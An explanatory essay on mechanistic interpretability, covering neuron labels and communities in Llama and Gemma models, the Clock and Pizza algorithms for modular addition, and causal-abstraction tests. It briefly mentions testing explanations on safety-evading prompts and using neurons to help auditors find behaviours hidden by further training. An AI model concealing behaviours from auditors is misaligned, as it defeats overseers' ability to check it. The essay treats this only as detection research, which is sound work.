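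Results like these also depend on which texts the researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is useful when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes checking whether it tells us more than reading the prompt would. It suggests testing explanations on gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. A label that summarises ordinary web pages could easily fail on all of these.

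### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues tested only one model when they measured how many activations a model can do without. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models, counting how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading the labels for a single token, at one label a second, would take more than three days.

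In the same study, the researchers question how much of the apparent selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when tested only on tokens that the router had sent to them. They looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead. A neuron that receives only legal text can appear to respond specifically to contracts even if it isn't very selective. The researchers haven't yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it is handling.

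Keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact takes 286,000 neurons, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. A large number of neurons could still run a simple algorithm, since a program can apply one short rule to a million numbers. But to understand the network, we would need to know that rule as well as the labels.

### What a neuron adds

Most labels leave out a neuron's effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", a word missing from its automatic label. Cammarata describes a similar oversight with the Titanic neuron. Its apparently unrelated activity was often a prediction that the next word would be "boat", which was missed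 because the labelling tool used only the preceding words.

Neurons look less likely to mix unrelated concepts when judged by their effects than when judged by their inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making the model recall a fact incorrectly usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

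This knowledge is already useful for tasks that don't require knowing the steps of the network's algorithm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons by what activates them and by what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

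### Six neurons for "an"

To explain a computation in terms of neurons, researchers have to find out which neurons work together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction. They grouped neurons that influenced the same predictions unusually often into candidate communities, then tested each community on new prompts. A community is necessary if removing it disrupts the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives the removal of almost every other feed-forward neuron in the same layers.

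One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model more likely to predict words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", which fits the meaning of the sentence but is ungrammatical after "an".

Shilov and colleagues measured the disruption by KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-word probabilities don't change. They count 0.7 or more as disrupting a prediction and 0.2 or less as preserving it. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. When they instead removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, the divergence was 0.053.

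So the six are necessary and sufficient only for what those six layers contribute. The attention layers and the other 26 feed-forward layers were still running, and the choice of "crucial" suggests that they had determined what sort of word would fit the sentence.

The researchers also tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts, removing the other neurons in those layers as before:

| Neurons left on, by layer | Average KL divergence |
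|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14 | 0.06 |
| 2, 5, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but removing it alone makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Perhaps each neuron adds to the scores of words that begin with a vowel, and once the total is high enough, further additions hardly matter. That would be a simple rule of combination. But the table doesn't show whether the neuron in layer 14 detects "an" directly or relies partly on the one in layer 5, so it doesn't establish the order of the steps.

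Other communities are organised differently. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues expect that some communities carry out successive steps while others repeat one simple contribution, but they leave identifying which is which to later work.

These communities don't explain most of the model's behaviour. On new prompts, they explain the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for a random baseline, and they explain twelve or more layers in 3.3%. Many of the communities complete stock phrases such as "made up", and only 3.7% of those the researchers classified involve retrieval or computation. The method also covers only the last token of a prompt, so with "2+5=" it would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at those earlier tokens.

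### The same labels, different algorithms

A network that judges whether a film review is favourable might have one neuron labelled "insult", another labelled "the word 'not'", and a third, in a later layer, labelled "an insult with 'not' in front of it". All three labels are accurate. Given "not bad", the insult neuron lowers the score by 1 and the third neuron raises it. The review counts as favourable if the third neuron raises the score by 2, but unfavourable if it raises it by only half a point. The labels are the same in both cases because they don't describe the third neuron's outgoing weight, which sets the size of the increase.

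The labels also don't show how the third neuron gets its activation. It might combine the other two, in which case it will also handle "not insipid". Or it might have memorised "not bad" and a few dozen other common phrases, and fail on "not insipid". A researcher could find out by switching off the "not" neuron while the network processes "not bad". The third neuron will become inactive if it combines the other two, and stay active if it recognises the phrase directly.

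Labels for the neurons in every layer are much more informative than labels for a few, because some of the labels name intermediate results. The label on the third neuron gives good reason to suspect that the network handles negation, and it suggests the experiment that would test this. If the figures in Cammarata's essay are correct, it makes such suspicions far easier to form.

Shilov and colleagues found a community of 42 neurons, spread over four layers, that supports multiplication and division. Given "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", the model correctly answers 47, but without the community its first choice is 43. "Multiplication" is a fair label for the group, but it would be equally fair whether the model divides 799 by 17, tries out likely factors, or recalls an answer it saw in training.

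## What does a recovered algorithm look like?

The standard example of an algorithm recovered from a trained network is one for modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. 100 + 50 is 37 mod 113, because dividing 150 by 113 leaves 37. Clocks work mod 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to compute a + b mod 113. It takes three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It has one attention layer with four heads, followed by one feed-forward layer with 512 neurons. The tokens don't encode the numbers' sizes, so in an untrained network, 8 is no closer to 9 than to 90.

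There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon memorised those and got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed jump known as grokking. It couldn't have memorised answers to questions it had never seen, so it must have found a method.

### Adding on a clock face

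The method resembles reading a clock. The numbers 1 to 12 sit around a circle, 30° apart, with 12 at 0°. Computing 8 + 6 means adding the angle of 8, which is 240°, to the angle of 6, which is 180°. The total is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, and the number at 60° is 2. There is no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn ends where it began.

A network doesn't have to store an angle as such. It can store the point on the circle at that angle, whose coordinates are the angle's cosine and sine. The number 8 is then (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

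cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6, the first gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the correct angle.

The last step scores every possible answer c. It multiplies the first coordinate of the sum by the first coordinate of c, does the same with the second coordinates, and adds the two products. The result is the cosine of the angle between the sum and c. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, 12 and 4 score 0.5, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

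### The same method on five circles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network does this on five circles at once. The circles differ in how far apart they place consecutive numbers. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn beyond the one before, an angle written w. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first of these circles, w is about 44.6°, so the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are at 0°, 44.6° and 89.2°. For each circle, the network follows three steps:

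1. The weights that read the tokens turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output weights combine those two values into cos(w(a + b − c)) for each answer c.

The output weights also add up the results from the five circles, so the score for c is a weighted sum of five cosines. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1.

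One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, since only the right answer scores exactly 1. But on the circle of frequency 14, eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and a tiny error could make it score higher than the right answer. On the circle of frequency 35, the same wrong answer is nearly opposite the right one. The table shows the scores on three of the circles and the total when all five count equally.

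| Error in the answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 52 | Total of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers with the highest total are those off by 16, so the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.002 to about 2.4. Answers off by 1 have much lower totals, so being close to the right answer doesn't help.

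### How the evidence could have come out otherwise

The first evidence comes from the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of frequencies 1 to 56. When the researchers applied it to the weights that read the tokens, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of those. The weights leading from the feed-forward neurons to the scores contained the same five, with a remainder of under 0.55%.

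The isolated peaks at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 fit neither of two other methods. If the network had placed the numbers along a line, added them, and subtracted 113 when the total was too large, the peaks would look different, because a straight line rewritten as waves is mostly frequency 1, with steadily less of 2, 3 and so on. A memorised table would probably have been spread over all 56 frequencies. But the peaks only show how the network represents numbers, and a network could put numbers on circles without adding their angles.

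The activations are better evidence that it adds them. According to the algorithm, two particular weighted sums of the neurons' activations should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for each circle. Across all ten sums, these formulas accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. For frequency 14, one of the sums was approximately

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity for cos(A + B) requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. If the second had been 10, the expression would have equalled 27.3 cos(w(a + b)) + 17.3 cos(w(a − b)), and the network would have treated 50 + 50 differently from 40 + 60. The formulas for individual neurons are less exact. A formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but describes the other 79 less well.

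A third test fits the formula to the final scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 questions, or about 1.4 million in all. A weighted sum of the five cosines, with only five adjustable coefficients, accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores. Any network that answers correctly would fit to some degree, because it has to give its highest score where c equals a + b. But if the network had given the right answer one high score and every wrong answer the same low score, all 56 frequencies would have contributed equally, and five of them would have accounted for 5/56 of the variation, or about 9%.

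These three tests are correlational, so the researchers also intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss. The loss is close to 0 when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answers, and 4.7 when it gives all 113 possible answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
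| Keep only the ten weighted sums of activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten sums changed the network's performance, so the circles are not a by-product, like a unit that detects dogs but has no outgoing weights. Keeping only those sums did not hurt performance, so the network does not also rely on a second method. Some of the changes lowered the loss, but only trivially, since the untouched network already gave right answers a probability of about 99.99998%. The researchers also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the scores in turn, and only the five that the algorithm uses made a difference.

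*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control in networks trained on addition mod 31. It ranks the frequencies by weight size alone, then compares keeping or removing the top few with keeping or removing the same number chosen at random. The networks again depended on a small set of frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. All four passed the same tests, but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Someone who had labelled every neuron in the first network by its frequency would have to relabel the second, but the three steps would still be correct.

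Knowing the steps also let the researchers watch the algorithm form. At intervals during training, they removed the finished network's five frequencies from the scores and checked how well the network still did on its training questions. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing them did more and more harm, although the network was still getting unfamiliar questions wrong. The network was gradually building the new method, but its answers didn't show this because what it had memorised still interfered. Its answers to unfamiliar questions improved suddenly only later, as it discarded what it had memorised.

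### Where does the multiplication happen?

Step 2 is the least complete part of this account. The trigonometric identities require multiplying numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, but a feed-forward neuron only adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. Attention can multiply, because it scales the information from one token by a weight that depends on the tokens. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads seem only to amplify the signals from all five circles. So the feed-forward layer must somehow compute the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

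In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition mod 59. One kind had ordinary attention. The other had attention fixed to give a and b equal weight, so its attention couldn't multiply. Both learned to answer every question correctly, and both put the numbers on circles. The researchers called the method that uses trigonometric identities the Clock, and argued that the networks with fixed attention use a different method, which they called the Pizza.

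### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which gives the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so the halfway point is at 210°, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. The halfway points for all other pairs that add up to 2 lie on the straight line through this point and the centre. For 7 + 7 the halfway point is on the rim at 210°, for 1 + 1 it is on the rim at 30°, and for 11 + 3 it is halfway to the rim at 30°. Each possible answer has its own line, and the region around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

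The network then has to treat 30° and 210° as the same answer. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60°. To double an angle t without multiplying, the network can use the approximation

cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|,

where the bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. Two ordinary neurons can compute such an absolute value, one active when the number is positive and the other when it is negative. A similar formula, with the angle shifted by 45°, gives sin(2t).

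For 8 + 6, these formulas give the point (0.32, 0.61), at an angle of about 63°. The nearest number on the clock is 2, at 60°. Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more elaborate approximation. In one network without attention, which they examined weight by weight, 44 neurons worked together on a single circle, and their combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle.

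The Pizza algorithm has trouble when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 8. All the lines cross at the centre, so the network can't tell which answer is right. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

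The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is 1 when a and b are equal and falls to 0 when they are opposite. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles helps because numbers nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When the researchers reduced the network with fixed attention to a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of questions correctly, and its mistakes depended on the difference between a and b.

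### Telling the two apart

The two kinds of network give the same answers, but their scores differ. In the network with fixed attention, the researchers isolated one circle at a time and compared the scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for 75%. The wrong formula's high result is worrying because, if nobody had thought of the Pizza, researchers might have taken 75% as rough confirmation of the Clock. A Pizza network would also pass several of the earlier tests, since its weights contain only a few frequencies and removing them would ruin its answers.

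Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements that don't require isolating a circle. For the first, distance irrelevance, they group questions by the difference between a and b, then divide the typical variation in the right answer's score within each group by the variation over all questions. A low value means the score depends heavily on the difference, as the Pizza formula predicts.

The second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the point for a and in the point for b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two points, so the responses are the same and the measure is 100%. The Clock algorithm multiplies the two, so its response to a change in one depends on the value of the other.

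| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Networks with little attention mostly looked like Pizzas and those with more looked like Clocks, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed more attention to produce a Clock. Some networks may be hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

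The two algorithms in these comparisons describe only a minority of the trained networks, even on this simple task. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and about 10% of those with two to four layers had clean circles. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. The researchers left the methods those networks use for later study.

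### Is the Clock really a Pizza?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined what the feed-forward neurons receive from the attention layer in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. The input pairs filled a disc, as in the Pizza network. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would have arrived at the same point on a circle. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and found that those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention had very similar patterns of activity. They concluded that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

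This is good evidence that attention does only a small part of the multiplication, which fits the earlier finding that only two of four heads multiplied anything. But the claim that the two designs run the same algorithm goes too far. The paper reports that neither of the older measurements always separates the two designs, yet its own statistics show a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity. It also reports that, with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons respond to the added angle. The network called a Clock may mostly run the Pizza algorithm, along with some of the Clock's multiplication.

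He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how feed-forward neurons can do the rest. They studied networks without attention, in which each neuron carries a single frequency. Such a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the neuron's phase, the angle by which its wave is shifted. The sum is equal to

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

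In their mathematical analysis, He and colleagues assume that a neuron squares its input. Squaring a cosine produces a cosine of twice the angle, so the neuron's activation contains the wave cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The neuron's outgoing weights follow the wave cos(wc + 2φ), whose phase is exactly twice the incoming phase. Multiplying these two waves gives half of cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs, plus half of an unwanted wave, cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ).

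Unlike the score, the unwanted wave depends on the neuron's phase. In the trained networks, neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their unwanted waves cancel when the output layer adds them up. He et al. compare this to a majority vote. They trained networks with ordinary neurons, which cut off negative totals, and found the same doubled and evenly spread phases.

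In this account, no single neuron computes the sum, because the unwanted waves cancel only across many neurons. The factor that contains a − b remains, now squared, so these networks handle opposite numbers poorly, as the Pizza algorithm does.

The account assumes that each neuron settles on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that this doesn't always happen in a network with only one neuron. The networks in the other studies have hundreds of neurons, but the counterexample means that training on modular addition doesn't by itself guarantee a single frequency per neuron.

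### One algorithm for both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are both versions of a more general algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you do arithmetic mod 91 by working mod 7 and mod 13 separately, because 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose you want to add 50 and 51. Mod 7, they become 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Mod 13, they become 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 mod 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, which matches the direct calculation, 101 − 91 = 10.

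This doesn't work mod 113 or mod 59, because both numbers are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with looser groups. On the circle of frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 nearly coincide, so that circle can narrow the answer to a group such as 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53, but can barely distinguish between them. On the circle of frequency 35, numbers that differ by 42 nearly coincide, which gives a different group. The right answer is the number in every circle's group. By this account, Clocks and Pizzas differ only in how they find the groups.

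The researchers tested this on transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers. They predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, as the number of factors does in the exact theorem, and it did. But this doesn't favour their account over the older one, because the proof assumes only that the scores are sums of cosines. Their results for addition mod 66 are stronger evidence. Since 66 has factors, some frequencies divide the numbers into exact groups, and networks of every design learned those frequencies more often than others, which neither the Clock nor the Pizza by itself gives any reason to expect.

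The definition of the general algorithm is also easy to satisfy. The paper proves that neurons respond to these loose groups, but it notes that any neuron whose response follows a wave would meet the definition. The researchers still don't know why some network designs learn a handful of frequencies while others learn every possible one, and they ask whether the networks are doing something no one has noticed.

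### What counts as the same algorithm

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two depends partly on the networks and partly on what "algorithm" means. Computer scientists disagree about the word's meaning even for programs they wrote themselves. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version takes remainders. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. Another version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 48 becomes 30 and then 12, 18 becomes 6, and 12 becomes 6.

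The two versions produce different intermediate values, and the second takes more steps. Most mathematicians would call both of them Euclid's algorithm. If a programmer wrote both for a machine that represents numbers as tally marks and divides by repeated subtraction, the two programs could be identical.

Blass and colleagues argue that no definition of "same algorithm" suits every purpose, and they show that small changes can add up. The sorting method quicksort starts by choosing one item from a list and comparing the others with it. A common variant takes three items and chooses the one with the middle value. Taking five or seven hardly seems to make it a new algorithm, but taking the whole list would mean doing most of the sorting before quicksort had started. The transformers with partly fixed attention form a similar series, from a Pizza to something closer to a Clock, with no obvious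 point where one algorithm becomes the other.

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes the two extremes. At one, every program is its own algorithm. At the other, any two programs that always give the same answers count as the same. For networks that add mod 59, the first would make every training run a separate discovery, and the second would leave nothing to find inside. The useful descriptions are in between:

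| Level of description | Do the Clock and the Pizza match? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, both are always right |
| Combining several circles to single out one answer | Yes |
| Combining a and b on one circle | No, one multiplies coordinates and the other averages points and doubles the angle |
| Frequencies and individual weights | No, but neither do two networks of the same design |

Each level is useful for different predictions. The difference between Clock and Pizza doesn't matter for predicting roughly how many frequencies a network will learn for a modulus of 1,000. It does matter for predicting which questions the network will get wrong after losing some of its circles, because the Pizza fails on numbers that are nearly opposite and the Clock doesn't. Researchers have to choose which intermediate values must match before they can ask whether two networks run the same algorithm. If only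 the scores for each circle must match, a Clock and a Pizza match approximately, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. They don't match if the values entering the feed-forward layer are included, because those values would form a circle in a true Clock but form a disc in a Pizza.

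## When does a network count as running a given algorithm?

The theory of causal abstraction gives an exact test. A network runs an algorithm if changing the network's activations always has the same effect as changing the corresponding values in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory and shows how many existing methods, from ablation to circuit analysis, fit into it. Changing a 24 to a 25 in the middle of a multiplication was an informal version of this test.

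### Variables and rules

The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the right answer is "true" if the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) both match or if neither does. So (triangle, triangle, square, square) and (triangle, square, triangle, pentagon) are true, but (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) is false. Psychologists have long used the task to test reasoning about relations.

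A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. *Left* is true if a = b, *Right* is true if c = d, and the answer is true if *Left* and *Right* are equal. In causal abstraction, an algorithm consists of variables like these, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

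A network fits the same description, with activations as its variables and rules that come from its weights. Here is a small network for this task, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. It codes a triangle as 1, a square as 2 and a pentagon as 4, and computes

p = |a − b|

q = |c − d|

score = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q).

It outputs "false" if the score is positive and "true" otherwise. If only one pair matches, one of p and q is 0, the other is positive, and the score is a tenth of the positive one. The score is 0 if both pairs match and negative if neither does.

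### The definition

An alignment map specifies which activations stand for each variable in the algorithm and how to translate their values into the variable's values. In this network, p stands for *Left*, with 0 meaning true and 1, 2 or 3 meaning false, and q stands for *Right* in the same way. The map leaves out activations that don't stand for any variable, such as |p − q|.

Call the network N, the algorithm A and the alignment map τ. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under τ if

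τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), τ(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate. N(x, i) stands for all the activations the network produces on x after the intervention, and A(τ(x), τ(i)) stands for the values of all the algorithm's variables after the translated intervention. On the left of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. Both routes must always end with the same values.

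For example, take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and set p to 3. Since q is 1, the score is 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, and the network outputs "true". In the algorithm, this intervention sets *Left* to false. *Right* is already false, so the algorithm also outputs "true". No input makes p equal 0.5, so setting p to 0.5 has no translation, and the definition places no requirement on the result.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

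Nobody knows in advance which activation values in a trained network represent "false". Researchers therefore use an interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with the one the network produces on a second input. They call the original input the base and the second input the source.

Let the base be (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source be (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). The network outputs "false" for both. We then copy p from the source into the base. If p carries *Left*, then *Left* becomes false, *Right* stays false, and the answer should be true. After the copy, p and q are both 1, the score is −1.8, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. Since both original inputs gave "false", the swap did more than copy the source's answer.

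Suppose someone proposes instead that p carries the identity of the first object, and that the network compares it with the second object later. An algorithm that works this way also solves the task perfectly, so the network's ordinary answers can't rule it out. Neither can the swap above. It would turn the base into (square, triangle, triangle, square), in which neither pair matches, so this hypothesis also predicts "true". Other sources do separate the two hypotheses:

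| First pair in the source | Prediction if p carries "a = b" | Prediction if p carries a | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle, triangle | false | false | false |
| square, triangle | true | true | true |
| square, square | false | true | false |
| triangle, square | true | false | true |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. Across all these pairs, the correct hypothesis scores 100% and the wrong one scores 56%.

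An activation with no effect on the output would also score 56%, because the algorithm predicts that the answer won't change in five out of nine swaps. The wrong hypothesis's 56% therefore doesn't mean it is half right. The measure is also weaker than the definition because it compares only the final answers, not the intermediate variables.

### Information the network never uses

A probe can read a value from activations that don't affect the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second unit, and the other two have outgoing weights of zero.

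A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but this doesn't establish that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. We can test this by running the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) while replacing the first unit's activation with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6). The proposed algorithm would give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but the network still outputs 6.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88% right on a difficult test. The algorithm they looked for compares matching phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea", and combines the results until it has compared the whole sentences. Probes could recover the relation between the two sentences' objects from nearly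 every location the researchers tried, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few.

They chose those locations by hand, mostly at the tokens of the phrases in question, because testing every possible location would have taken too long. At each location they swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 inputs, about a million swaps. They didn't expect every swap to work, so they looked for the largest group of inputs within which every swap did. For almost every step of the algorithm, they found a sizeable group in BERT. The groups were much smaller in a simpler network that got only 46% of the test right. These results are good evidence that BERT computes many of these intermediate relations on some inputs. But because each step was tested separately, they aren't evidence that BERT runs the whole algorithm on any particular input.

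### Rotating the activations

Searching among whole neurons can miss an algorithm that is really there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. The network should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y

h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y,

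and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches that, with a total of 1.88.

If h₁ stands for x and h₂ for y, copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should make both variables 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". But h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

The hypothesis fails because each neuron mixes x and y. The weights rotate the point (x, y) by 20°, and rotating it back separates the two inputs again:

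0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x

0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ = y.

If we rotate the activations, swap the first coordinate, and then undo the rotation, the neurons add up to 1.88 and the network outputs "true". Every swap works in the rotated coordinates. The network was already running the algorithm, but no single neuron represented either variable.

In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and Wu's paper introduced, finds one by training:

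1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets.
2. Take a base and one or more sources, and work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap.
3. Perform the swap in the rotated coordinates and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's answer, and repeat.

The network's own weights never change. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable, a number otherwise found by trial and error.

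Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which they had trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of four numbers. The network answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in its training data. The table shows the interchange-intervention accuracy with eight coordinates per variable, and the best result from a search through groups of neurons.

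| Hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer carries "a = b" and "c = d" (rotation) | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Layer carries "a = b" (rotation) | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Layer carries the identity of a (rotation) | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Layer carries "a = b" and "c = d" (groups of neurons) | 60% | 56% | 52% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The first layer therefore seems to carry both equalities, spread across its neurons, and researchers who looked only at groups of neurons would have rejected the right algorithm. Later layers may score low because the network has already started combining the two equalities.

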